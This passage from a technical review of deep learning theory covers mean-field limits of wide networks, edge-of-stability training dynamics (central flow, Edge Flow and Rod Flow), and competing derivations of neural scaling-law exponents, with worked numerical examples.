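These tables are enough because the initial weights are random. A neuron in the next layer adds up n activities multiplied by such weights, and as n goes to infinity the sum becomes Gaussian. Covariances between pairs completely determine a zero-mean Gaussian distribution, so the theory needs no separate table for triples. The tables determine how a typical neuron behaves throughout training, and averaging over neurons must give back the same tables, which is the consistency condition to solve. Because the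 same weights carry activities forwards and gradients backwards, the theory must also include how activities respond to earlier gradients and how gradients respond to earlier activities.

For nonlinear neurons, researchers usually solve the condition by guessing the tables, simulating many random neurons, averaging the results to update the tables, and repeating until the tables stop changing. With P examples and T training steps, each table has (PT)² entries, and drawing the random neurons the standard way takes about (PT)³ operations. For 100 examples and 100 steps, that is 100 million entries and a trillion operations. Increasing both P and T tenfold would multiply the entries by 10,000 and the operations by a million.

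Training an actual network with n neurons per layer takes roughly PTn² operations for each layer. By this count, solving the theory takes less computation only if n is larger than PT, which is 10,000 in the small example. The theory therefore explains what a very wide network does, but solving it is rarely faster than training a network. It also leaves out the random differences between finite networks, which must be added as corrections. Huang and Deng call the effects of finite width and finite data the key frontier for this kind of theory.

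### Letting the data grow with the network

So far the training set has stayed the same size while the network grew, so the network ends up with far more weights than examples. Simon and colleagues point out that such a network can fit its data perfectly, so this limit cannot explain how the loss depends on model size when data and model grow together. A joint limit sends two quantities to infinity while holding their ratio fixed. In the earlier signal calculation, the relative variance is zero if the width goes to infinity first and infinite if the depth goes first. If they grow together with a fixed ratio r of depth to width, the relative variance is e^(5r) − 1, so both still affect the result.

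In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) use a joint limit for fully connected networks with nonlinear neurons, in which the width of each layer grows in proportion to the number of input components d and the number of examples grows in proportion to d². A layer with about d inputs and d neurons has about d² weights, so the network has about as many weights as examples. The number of examples matters because earlier work had found that, with only about d of them, such networks learn much as a well-tuned kernel would.

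The derivation rests on three further premises:

- The inputs are random Gaussian numbers with no structure.
- The desired outputs come from a "teacher", a network of the same architecture with random weights, possibly with noise added.
- The "student" learns by optimal Bayesian inference. It considers every set of weights that could have produced the data, gives each its correct probability and averages their predictions.

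No method can have a lower average squared error on this task, so the result is a limit on what anyone could learn from a given amount of data. Barbier and colleagues predict that the student improves through sudden changes, called specialisation transitions. Before a layer's transition, the student's weights in that layer do not resemble the teacher's, although its predictions may already be better than chance. After the transition, the student's neurons in that layer begin to match particular neurons in the teacher. As the amount of data increases, the layers nearest the input specialise first, and neurons in the same layer can specialise at different amounts of data. Deeper teachers are harder to learn.

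In one experiment with 150 inputs and a hidden layer of 75 neurons, the optimally trained network beat a model with 33,750 fixed random features, about three times the number of weights in the network. But the researchers started the network close to the teacher's weights, which are unknown in a real problem. They report that, depending on the teacher, practical training methods can get stuck at a worse solution, which the theory also predicts. The theory describes what a network can learn from the data but does not cover how training proceeds.

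The assumption about the inputs is probably the least realistic, since photographs and text are highly structured. The assumed balance between data and weights is more realistic. Barbier and colleagues note that large language models train most efficiently when the number of weights and the amount of text increase in equal proportion.

### Are finite networks approximations to infinite ones?

Many theorists believe that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. They compare it to solving a differential equation numerically on a grid that replaces continuous space and time, where a finer grid gives a smaller error. A network's width and depth correspond to space and time. If the hypothesis is right, making a network finite typically worsens its performance and is worthwhile only because it saves data,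 time, memory and computation.

Some of the evidence is favourable. The leading correction accounts for the average kernel of quite narrow networks. In Yang and Hu's word-analogy experiment, wider finite networks performed more like the infinite one. The transfer of learning rates under μP also makes sense if small and large networks approximate the same limit, though weight decay complicates that explanation. But none of this shows that the features of a trained language model are close to those of an infinite one. A direct comparison would require solving for the infinite network, and dynamical mean-field theory needs too much computation for that.

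According to Simon and colleagues, a general benefit of finite size that cannot be had in any other way would refute the hypothesis. Huang and Yau cite experiments in which convolutional networks, a common design for images, outperformed their infinitely wide, fixed-kernel versions by 5–6%. They think this is probably because the kernel of a finite network changes during training. But an infinitely wide network can also learn features if its output is scaled differently, so the finding is evidence against the fixed-feature limit, not against infinite limits in general.

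This reply is sound, but it also shows that the hypothesis is hard to refute, because whenever a finite network does better than one limit, a defender can look for another limit that matches it. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has made the hypothesis precise or proved it. A fair test would require specifying the limit in advance, including how depth, data and learning rate change as the width grows. The learning rate may be the hardest of these to treat as a mere approximation, because large steps can make training follow a different path from gradient flow.

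## Gradient descent at the edge of stability

Most of the derivations so far replaced gradient descent with gradient flow. This is reasonable if every step is small enough to lower the loss, and theorists long assumed that ordinary training met this condition. Experiments published in 2021 showed that it usually doesn't, and theorists have since developed a new description of training based on these results.

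### The classical condition on step size

The condition concerns the sharpness, or largest curvature, of the loss. Suppose the loss depends on one weight x and has the form L = ½Sx², which has curvature S. The gradient is Sx, so one step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. As with the errors in the fixed-feature theory, x shrinks towards zero if S is below 2/η and grows in magnitude if S is above it.

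For η = 0.02, the threshold is 100. At a curvature of 99, the multiplier is −0.98, and 100 steps shrink x to about 13% of its starting size. At a curvature of 101, the multiplier is −1.02, and 100 steps multiply x by about 7 and the loss by about 52. With many weights, a quadratic loss splits into perpendicular directions that each follow this rule, so training is stable only if the curvature in the sharpest direction is below the threshold.

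A similar guarantee holds for losses of other shapes. If the curvature along a step never exceeds S, the step lowers the loss by at least η(1 − ηS/2) times the squared length of the gradient. This amount is positive whenever S is below 2/η, and many proofs that gradient descent works start by assuming that S is below this threshold.

### Rising sharpness in real networks

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness of networks during training. They used the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness of small batches. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons each, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a learning rate small enough to put the threshold at 600, the sharpness rose through nearly all of training without reaching that threshold. They call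 this rise progressive sharpening.

They then raised the learning rate to 0.01, which lowers the threshold to 200. When the sharpness reached 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little further each time, as the quadratic calculation predicts. After about 215 steps, the swings were large enough to make the loss jump. On a quadratic loss the swings would have kept growing, but here the sharpness stopped rising and stayed at or just above 200. The loss rose on many individual steps but kept falling over hundreds of steps. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

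In another run, cutting the learning rate at step 6,000 raised the threshold from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped near 300. This is good evidence that the sharpness had stopped rising earlier because of the learning rate, not on its own.

They found the same behaviour in eleven small architectures, each trained with two kinds of loss, and in deep linear networks, three standard image networks and a transformer trained on text. Momentum carries a fraction β of each step over into the next. In its usual form it raises the threshold to (2 + 2β)/η, and the sharpness levelled off there instead. The main exception is that with cross-entropy loss the sharpness typically drops at the end of training, because the loss flattens once the network's predictions are confident.

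Keeping the sharpness below the threshold would have made training very slow. When the researchers followed gradient flow numerically for VGG, one of the image networks, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To remain stable throughout, gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps. The threshold at that rate is 12.5, less than 1% of the peak sharpness under gradient flow, so gradient descent and gradient flow must have taken very different paths.

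An old rule of thumb is to set the learning rate to one over the current sharpness, so that the loss falls at every step. In the researchers' tests, training this way was slower than training with the learning rate fixed at one over the initial sharpness, even though the fixed rate often made the loss go up.

Other groups had seen parts of this behaviour from 2018 onwards, and Cohen, Kaur and colleagues credit Jastrzębski and others with conjecturing it in 2020. Gradient flow is still useful, because in many of the networks, though not all, gradient descent stayed close to it until the sharpness reached 2/η. After that, the classical proofs no longer applied, and nobody could explain why training didn't diverge.

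### Why the swings do not run away

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found the explanation by expanding the loss to one order higher than usual. Let w̄ be the centre of the swings, u the sharpest direction and x the current displacement along it. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S.

The first term is the ordinary gradient at the centre. The second pushes the weights back across the valley and causes the swings. The third contains ∇S, the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. It appears because the loss at distance x from the valley floor is ½Sx² higher than on the floor, so moving to a flatter part of the valley lowers the loss. When x changes sign, the second term reverses but the third does not, because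 it depends on x². Over successive steps, the swings therefore cancel while the pushes towards lower sharpness add up.

A loss with only two weights shows the whole cycle. Let L = ½yx² − py, where y is the curvature of the valley. The term −py makes the loss fall as y increases, and stands in for whatever makes real networks sharpen. One step of gradient descent gives

x(new) = (1 − ηy)x and y(new) = y + η(p − ½x²).

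With η = 0.02 and p = 0.5, y rises by 0.01 per step while x is tiny. Suppose x is 0.01 when y reaches the threshold of 100. The swings in x then grow, but y keeps rising until x² exceeds 1, when y is about 102. The swings keep growing to about 3.4 and drive y down to about 98. They shrink once y is below 100, so y starts to rise again and the cycle repeats. This feedback, which Damian, Nichani and Lee call self-stabilisation, keeps the curvature near 100.

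They also proved more generally that, with a single unstable direction and under certain conditions, gradient descent follows nearly the path it would take if the sharpness could not exceed 2/η. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, point out that training on simple problems such as two-layer networks can also avoid diverging at high sharpness, but the sharpness often ends well below 2/η. They constructed a simple function for which the sharpness ends just below 2/η, as it does in real networks, and proved why.

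### The central flow

Following every swing is hard because, when several directions are unstable at once, their swings affect one another and the motion is often chaotic. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes only the path of the centre, averaged over many swings.

In the two-weight example, the curvature y returns to its starting value after a full cycle, so its rises and falls cancel and the average of ½x² must equal p. The average of x² is therefore 2p, or 1, whatever the shape of the swings.

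The general argument is similar. Averaging the three-term gradient removes the second term, because x averages to zero. If σ² is the average of x², and one unit of time is one step, the centre moves according to

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S].

This equation is the central flow. The value of σ² is still unknown, but we can find it by requiring the sharpness to stay at 2/η. By the chain rule, the sharpness changes at the rate

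dS/dt = η[−∇S·∇L − ½σ²|∇S|²].

The first part is the rise that gradient flow would produce, and the second is the reduction caused by the swings. They cancel when

σ² = −2∇S·∇L / |∇S|².

In the example, ∇S has length 1 and −∇S·∇L equals p, so the formula gives 2p again. If gradient flow would lower the sharpness, no swings are needed to hold it down, so σ² is zero and the central flow becomes ordinary gradient flow.

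Substituting σ² back into the flow removes exactly the part of the downhill movement that would raise the sharpness. The rest still lowers the loss, so training makes progress. For instance, if the downhill direction makes an angle of 60° with the direction of rising sharpness, the loss at the centre falls at 75% of its speed under gradient flow. The measured loss is higher than the loss at the centre, on average by σ²/η, because the weights oscillate between the valley walls. The measured loss can therefore jump up and down while the loss at the centre falls steadily.

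The learning rate thus sets how fast the weights move and also limits sharpness, which changes where they can go. Gradient flow includes only the first effect. The second is a form of implicit regularisation, a preference for some solutions over others that is not written into the loss.

When the curvature reaches 2/η in several directions, a covariance matrix replaces σ². Three conditions determine this matrix: no curvature may exceed 2/η, the weights may oscillate only in directions whose curvature equals 2/η, and no direction may have negative variance.

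### How well the central flow predicts training

Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested the central flow on three image networks trained on part of CIFAR-10 and three sequence models, including a transformer, trained to sort. Starting from the same initial weights, the central flow generally stayed close to gradient descent, while gradient flow drifted far from it. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the swings, even with three unstable directions at once.

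The predictions were less accurate at high learning rates, after very large spikes, and for networks with non-smooth neurons, such as those that replace negative inputs with zero. They were also less accurate for cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, than for squared error. The tests were small because computing the flow requires repeatedly finding the sharpest directions and working out how their curvature changes.

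The derivation also has gaps. It assumes that the swings are much faster than every other change and that higher-order terms in the expansion are negligible. It ignores fluctuations of the centre, although the sharpness visibly fluctuates. Most importantly, it solves for σ² using the experimental observation that sharpness stays near 2/η. The central flow therefore derives the path from an observed law, and the paper acknowledges that the support for it comes from experiments rather than proof.

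Its most surprising results concern RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. RMSProp divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. Cohen, Damian and colleagues first studied a version with one step size for all the weights. If the steps are too large, the weights swing and the gradients grow, which makes the steps smaller. At the edge of stability, the step size averages 2/S, the largest stable value, whatever the learning rate.

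The chosen learning rate instead controls how strongly the swings reduce the sharpness. In the extreme case where the average includes only the latest gradient, every step has length η. If the weights swing a distance x to either side of the valley floor, each step covers 2x, so x is η/2 and σ² is η²/4. A higher learning rate can therefore slow training at first, but it moves the weights to flatter regions where the rule takes larger steps. When the researchers removed the reduction in sharpness from the flow, training was slower in the long run. They found that reducing sharpness had the same benefit for full RMSProp.

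### Overshoots and loss spikes

The central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η from the moment it gets there. In real training the sharpness first overshoots and then swings around the threshold. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, captures this by giving the size of the swings its own equation. Each step multiplies that size by ηS − 1, or 1 + η(S − 2/η), which in continuous time becomes

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x.

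Here each step takes time η. A second equation turns the direction u towards the sharpest direction, and a third moves the centre along the average of the gradients at the two ends of the swing. Edge Flow's equations imply, without assuming it, that the sharpness stays near 2/η, provided that gradient flow keeps pushing the sharpness up.

Marion compared Edge Flow with gradient descent on four architectures and two kinds of loss, using small subsets of CIFAR-10. Edge Flow reproduced the overshoot and the damped swings after it. On one image network, Edge Flow and the central flow both tracked training well and stayed closer to each other than to gradient descent. This result independently supports the central flow and suggests that the overshoot has little effect on the long-term path.

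The delay behind the overshoot also explains the spikes in the loss. In the two-weight example, the swings add ½yx² to the loss, and this contribution peaks at about 12 times its average. If x were 0.1 instead of 0.01 when y crossed the threshold, the swings would become large enough to lower the curvature sooner. The curvature would peak at about 101.3 instead of 102, and the largest spike would be six to seven times the average.

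Marion found the same effect when simulating Edge Flow for a small three-layer network. Starting with larger swings reduced both the overshoot and the spike, and dividing each step of the centre's movement into eight smaller ones suppressed the spike without changing how the sharpness settled. He suggests that engineers could stabilise large training runs by adding a little noise along the sharpest direction or by taking finer steps near the threshold. These remedies are plausible, but a test on 400 images is weak evidence about whether they would work for a language model.

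Rod Flow, which Eric Regis and Sinho Chewi proposed earlier in 2026, treats two consecutive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod and follows its midpoint and extent. Marion objects that the original version does not capture self-stabilisation when training first reaches the edge. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, correct what they call a subtle error in it and show how it relates to the central flow. They start from a function of two points that Litman introduced the same year:

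A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − |w − w′|²/(2η).

Its derivatives are zero exactly when one step of gradient descent leads from w to w′ and the next leads back. Now let the two points be the ends of a swing of size x along the sharpest direction, with midpoint w̄. Half of A is then approximately

L(w̄) + ½(S − 2/η)x².

Moving w̄ downhill on this expression produces the same push towards lower sharpness as before, and moving x uphill produces Marion's equation for the size of the swings. The corrected Rod Flow does both at once, using the exact expression instead of the approximation. The central flow sets x² so that S cannot exceed 2/η.

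The two models differ in what they average over. The weights switch from one side of a centre to the other at every step, the size of these swings adjusts over many steps, and the centre drifts more slowly still. Rod Flow averages over only the switching, so it shows the fluctuations when training reaches the edge, while the central flow also averages over the adjustment in swing size. Regis and Chewi also derived both flows for momentum and Adam, which the original central flow did not cover. For AdamW, a common version of Adam with weight decay, both flows followed the training of a small network better than a flow without swings did.

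| Model | What sets the size of the swings | Sharpness on reaching the threshold | Learning rules covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | no swings | can keep rising | gradient descent |
| Central flow | the limit on sharpness | stays at the threshold | gradient descent, RMSProp, momentum, Adam |
| Edge Flow | its own equation | overshoots, then settles | gradient descent |
| Rod Flow | its own equation | fluctuates around the threshold | gradient descent, RMSProp, momentum, Adam |

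### Why sharpness rises in the first place

These models explain what happens when sharpness reaches the threshold, but none explains why it rises that far. Simon and colleagues list the edge of stability, along with scaling laws, among the simple empirical laws of deep learning, and the rise in sharpness can still fairly be called an empirical law.

Theorists can derive the rise in sharpness for deep linear networks. For example, when the two-weight network f(x) = abx learns a pattern of strength 4 from equal weights near zero, the sharpness starts near 4, dips to 2 and ends at 8. For nonlinear networks, Li, Wang and Li attempted an analysis in *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* that divides training into four phases. But in later work, Cohen, Damian and colleagues still described the rise as theoretically unexplained.

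For squared error, the sharpness is close to the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, suitably scaled, so the two usually rise together. In an infinitely wide network with fixed features, the kernel is constant and the sharpness cannot rise. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found less sharpening in wider networks, as this would predict, and also in shallower networks and on easier tasks. The rise therefore seems to be connected with changes in the features, but these results don't give a formula for how far the sharpness will rise.

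### Small random batches

The rule that sharpness settles at 2/η fails when training uses small random batches, as nearly all practical training does. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that the sharpness does not always settle, and that nobody can predict its level from the learning rate and batch size alone. It tends to be lower with smaller batches.

A simple case suggests why. Suppose the loss is the average over two examples, one with curvature 0 and the other with curvature 2S, so the full loss has curvature S. Each step trains on one example chosen at random and multiplies x by 1 or 1 − 2ηS. The average of x² shrinks only if S is below 1/η, half the usual threshold of 2/η. If both examples had curvature S, the threshold would still be 2/η. The threshold therefore depends on a property of the data, how much the curvature differs between examples.

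Cohen, Damian and colleagues expect that extending the central flow to random batches will be difficult, because the weights may not oscillate around a single smooth path. They suggest that a flow might still predict the loss curve or the network's outputs. For now, the theory is accurate only for full-batch training, which hardly anyone uses for large models, although similar effects on sharpness appear in training with random batches.

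### Sharpness and performance on new examples

Many researchers have suspected that flat solutions generalise better to new examples than sharp ones. If so, large learning rates would help networks generalise by limiting their sharpness. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim this. Cohen, Damian and colleagues note that some networks need large learning rates to generalise well, but add that the best results usually also need small batches, which their theory does not cover.

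Low sharpness cannot be sufficient on its own. In the two-weight network, a = b = 2 and a = 4, b = 1 both give f(x) = 4x, so they have the same test error. Yet with inputs of variance 1, the sharpness at a solution is a² + b², which is 8 in the first case and 17 in the second. Sharpness depends partly on how the network divides its function between the layers, which has no effect on its predictions for new examples.

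Among the solutions training reaches, the flatter ones may still tend to generalise better. Experiments that vary only the learning rate or batch size cannot easily show that flatness is the cause, because both settings also change the path of training in other ways. The central flow helps by separating the learning rate's effect on speed from its effect on sharpness. But it is built entirely from the training loss, so it cannot predict test error by itself.

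## Scaling laws: predicting the exponents

A language model's loss on unseen text falls so steadily with model size and data that a short formula, a sum of power laws, describes it. The exponents determine how much ten times as much data lowers the loss. Theorists have derived power laws from several incompatible premises, but they have rarely calculated an exponent from the data and then checked it.

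### What the exponent measures

A language model reads text in fragments called tokens and predicts the next one. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. For a model with N weights trained on D tokens, the usual formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The best-known measurements come from the Chinchilla experiments, which Hoffmann and others published in 2022. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted them in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* and got E = 1.82, A = 478, B = 2,144, α = 0.347 and β = 0.367. With these values, a model with a billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens has a loss of 1.82 + 0.36 + 0.35 = 2.53, so it typically gives the correct token a probability of about 8%. Ten times as much data divides the last term by 10^0.367, or 2.3, and raises the typical probability to about 10%.

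E is the lowest possible loss, set by the unpredictability of the text itself. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. Halving the data term takes 8 times as much data if its exponent is 1/3, and 1,024 times as much if it is 0.1.

Measured exponents depend heavily on the floor assumed in the fit. Suppose the model in the example is so large that the second term vanishes. Ten times as much data then lowers the loss from 2.17 to 1.97, and assuming a floor of zero would give an exponent of 0.04 instead of 0.367. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is why Kaplan and others found a data exponent of only 0.095 in 2020, while Hoffmann and others, who included a floor, found 0.28.

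### Forecasting without explaining

Engineers usually fit the formula to small runs and extrapolate. This works without any theory, but other methods can be more accurate. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained a small neural network on most of the Chinchilla measurements, its squared error on the rest was little more than half the formula's. They also fitted the data exponent separately for each model size and found values from about 0.3 to 0.6, so using a single exponent is a simplification. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a more flexible formula and reports considerably more accurate extrapolation when several quantities vary at once.

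A company can use such fits to predict the loss of its next training run. Explaining why the exponent is 0.37 and not 0.1, or predicting whether different data would change it, requires deriving the exponent from something measured separately.

### Data on a smooth surface

In 2020 Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed that the exponent depends on how many ways the data can vary. A photograph of a chair contains thousands of pixel values, but if only the camera's height, angle and distance change, all the photographs lie on a three-dimensional surface in the space of possible images.

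Suppose that natural data lie on a smooth surface of d dimensions and that the target varies smoothly along it. A network whose neurons replace negative inputs with zero computes a function made of flat pieces. With N weights it can place about N pieces, each about N^(−1/d) wide. The error of each piece is proportional to the square of its width, and the loss is proportional to the square of the error, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). Halving the width of every piece cuts the loss by a factor of 16 but requires 2^d times as many weights, which is 8 times as many in three dimensions and about a thousand times as many in ten.

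Kaplan and others fitted an exponent of 0.076 for the size of language models, which implies a dimension near 53. The refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.347 implies about 11.5. Neither estimate is a test of the theory, because a test requires measuring the dimension independently of the exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that text consists of discrete tokens, so it has no obvious surface to measure.

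### A power-law spectrum

In the fixed-feature theory, n examples provide n units of learning, which go mainly to the patterns with the largest kernel eigenvalues. Suppose the eigenvalue of the kth pattern is proportional to k^−(1+a), and the target's squared strength along that pattern is proportional to k^−(1+b). The network then learns most of roughly the first n patterns and little of the others. Its test error is about the sum of k^−(1+b) over all k above n, which is close to n^−b/b. With b = 0.3, ten times as many examples halve the error. (If b exceeds 2(1 + a), small errors left in the strongest patterns matter more and the exponent is 2(1 + a) instead.)

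Bahri and colleagues developed a version of this argument, as did Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan. Photographs do have power-law spectra, so the assumption about the data is reasonable for them, but the assumption that features stay fixed is not reasonable. Karkada and colleagues found that when features change, the time to learn a pattern with eigenvalue λ can grow as 1/√λ instead of 1/λ. In that case, by time t the feature-learning network has learned patterns up to about k = t^(2/(1+a)), compared with k = t^(1/(1+a)) for the fixed kernel. The exponent for training time therefore doubles, from b/(1 + a) to 2b/(1 + a).

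*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* likewise reports that the exponent can depend on whether the network learns features, and also on how researchers preprocess the data. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, cite solvable models by Bordelon and others in which the exponent also depends on the number of linear layers. In small transformers, Barkeshli and colleagues measured an exponent for model size of about 0.35 under the usual scaling of the weights and about 0.5 under μP, which keeps features changing at any width. The difference may come from μP, but the two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size, which could have caused it instead.

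### Skills in order of frequency

Michaud and others proposed in 2023 that a model learns separate skills, starting with those it needs most often. Suppose it needs skill k with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α), and that learning a skill removes a fixed amount of loss each time the skill is needed. After the model has learned N skills, the remaining loss is proportional to

Σ k^−(1+α) over k > N ≈ ∫ k^−(1+α) dk from N to infinity = N^−α/α.

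With α = 1/3, learning the first 1,000 skills leaves about 8% of the original loss, and learning the first 8,000 leaves about 4%. If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its number of weights, α is also the exponent for model size.

The exponent for data is smaller, because rare skills take more data to encounter. If a model must see each skill used a fixed number of times to learn it, D tokens are enough to learn skills with frequencies above about 1/D. These are the D^(1/(1+α)) most frequent skills, so the remaining loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). For α = 1/3, the data exponent is 1/4.

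*Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives the same formula and checks it at five rates of decay in skill frequency. When frequencies fell as k^−1.3, the formula gave 0.231 and the measured exponent was 0.240. When they fell as k^−2.1, the figures were 0.524 and 0.550. All five measurements were slightly above the predictions. The agreement is good, but these tests used known rates of decay, and nobody has a list of the skills in natural text with their frequencies.

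Even if skills follow a power law, the exponent for model size may not reflect it. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained a toy network to store many features in a layer of width m. When each stored feature had its own direction, the network kept about the m most frequent features, and the loss followed the sum above. When the network stored all the features in overlapping directions, the loss came from interference between them. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and the loss fell roughly as 1/m whether the frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line, unless they were very unequal. Four families of public language models also stored features in overlapping directions, and their loss roughly followed 1/m.

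### Why a power law is weak evidence

An exponent of 0.347 could mean a surface of 11.5 dimensions, a target whose squared strengths fall as k^−1.347, or skills whose frequencies fall as k^−1.347. Each theory has a number that can be chosen to match any measured exponent, so a match obtained this way doesn't show which theory is right, or whether any of them is.

Barkeshli and colleagues found that the loss can follow a power law even when the data has none, which makes the exponents harder to predict. They drew a random network of 8,192 points and about 53,000 links, generated walks that moved along a random link at each step, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point. Neither the links nor the walks contain a power law, but the loss followed one, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Power laws fitted the results much better than exponentials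 did. Counting how often each point follows another would give a data exponent of 1, so the 0.75 must come partly from how transformers learn.

The next experiments trained models on increasingly realistic imitations of English. The first imitation used only the frequencies of adjacent pairs of tokens, the second was text generated by a one-layer transformer, and the third was text generated by a two-layer transformer. The exponent for model size fell from 0.98 on the first to 0.55 on the second and 0.50 on the third. It was also about 0.5 for real text under the same training scheme. The data exponent stayed between 0.46 and 0.55 for all three imitations. A theory in which the data exponent depends on the structure of the data has to explain why such different texts gave nearly the same value.

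### Predicting the exponent from the text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far. It calculates the data exponent from two properties of a text. The uncertainty about the next token, given n previous tokens, falls towards its limit as n^−γ, and the correlation between two tokens n positions apart falls as n^−β.

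A sample of P tokens gives these correlations with a random error of about 1/√P. A model can therefore detect a correlation at distance n only if n^−β is larger than that, which is true up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). Suppose the model makes good use of every token within this distance and no use of tokens beyond it. Its loss is then the uncertainty that remains with that much context, so the part above the floor falls as

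P^(−γ/(2β)).

With β = 0.88, ten times as much text makes the usable context 3.7 times as long.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last two rows of the table show how the measured exponent changes as the fit includes larger datasets.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
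|---|---|---|
| γ, decay of uncertainty | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β, decay of correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
| Measured, first 5 points | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured, all points used | 0.149–0.175 (12 points) | 0.147–0.161 (8 points) |

The theory correctly predicts that TinyStories has the larger exponent. The measured ranges overlap the predicted ones, though only barely when the TinyStories fit includes all 12 points. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the prediction to fail once the usable context becomes as long as the model's window.

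They also tested the theory on each context length separately. If the theory is right, multiplying the loss by n^γ and dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) should make the learning curves for all context lengths coincide. The curves did line up, except that those for a LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories lined up best with β near 0.65, well below the measured 0.88.

The prediction is not fully independent of training experiments, because γ comes from trained models. Long contexts are too varied to estimate the uncertainty by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of their own best-trained networks. Different architectures, including some that are not transformers, gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. But using the formula still requires training a good model on the same text first, so for now it is more useful for explaining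 the exponent than for forecasting it.

The WikiText test is also rather loose. Correlations in WikiText follow two power laws instead of one, so the fit for β covers only distances up to 32 tokens, and the central estimate of γ comes from three points. The usable context in all the experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, while leading models have context windows of over 100,000 tokens. The assumption that models quickly learn to use nearby tokens held for contexts of up to 12 tokens on TinyStories. Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow networks and fixed kernels.

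### A fixed exponent of one third

Liu and colleagues derive a different exponent, 1/3, without assuming a power law in the data. A language model turns its scores for possible next tokens into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. To give one token a probability near 1, the model must score it much higher than the others.

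Suppose the scores are b times a fixed pattern that already ranks the tokens correctly. The model remains unsure only when the top two entries of the pattern differ by less than about 1/b. The share of such cases is proportional to 1/b, so the loss above the floor is about c/b for some constant c. Gradient flow then gives

db/dt = c/b²,

and so b³ = 3ct. The scores grow as t^(1/3) and the loss falls as t^(−1/3). Training eight times as long doubles the scores and halves the loss. Here t is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. In ordinary training, where the model sees each piece of text once, t is roughly proportional to the amount of data.

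The derivation assumes gradient flow, a next token that is usually quite predictable, and scores still well short of their final size. Its predictions fit the Pythia models, a public family with copies saved throughout training. Liu and Gore report fitted exponents between 0.31 and 0.37 for four of them. But the scores stopped growing late in training while the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues attribute this later progress to changes in the direction of the weights, for which they have no derivation. Earlier researchers had already published data exponents between 0.28 and 0.37, so the theory explains known values and did not predict them.

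Liu and Gore combine this result with a loss that falls as one over the width and one over the depth. The number of weights is proportional to the width squared times the depth, so if width and depth grow in proportion, the exponent for model size is also 1/3. Computation is proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, and the optimal balance between the two gives an exponent of 1/6 for computation. Halving the loss above its floor would then take 64 times as much computation. They hypothesize that changing the data or the architecture usually alters only the constants in front of the power laws.

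The hypothesis seems to conflict with the exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted and measured. Liu and Gore suggest that the smaller exponents belong to early training, before the model's predictions become sharp. The floor may also explain part of the gap, since Cagnetta and colleagues appear to have fitted γ and the measured exponents without subtracting a floor. If so, the predicted and measured exponents are both too low for the same reason, which makes their agreement less impressive.

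The two theories also differ in what limits performance. Cagnetta and colleagues trained their models for as long as was useful, so the limit was the amount of text, whereas Liu and Gore's derivation concerns the number of training steps. Training repeatedly on the same text could test which theory applies. Liu and Gore expect further steps to keep lowering the loss, but in Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, repetition cannot reveal a correlation that the sample is too small to show.

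### Describing natural data

All the theories that start from data reduce it to one or two numbers, such as a dimension, the slope of a spectrum, or γ and β. Simon and colleagues write that data distributions "have defied simple characterization", even though researchers can inspect every example. One reason is that no one knows the process that generates natural text. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that the entropy of natural text therefore has no intrinsic definition, and they estimate it from the floor of their fitted loss curves. As with γ, this description of the data requires a trained network, which makes it hard to separate the premise from the result.

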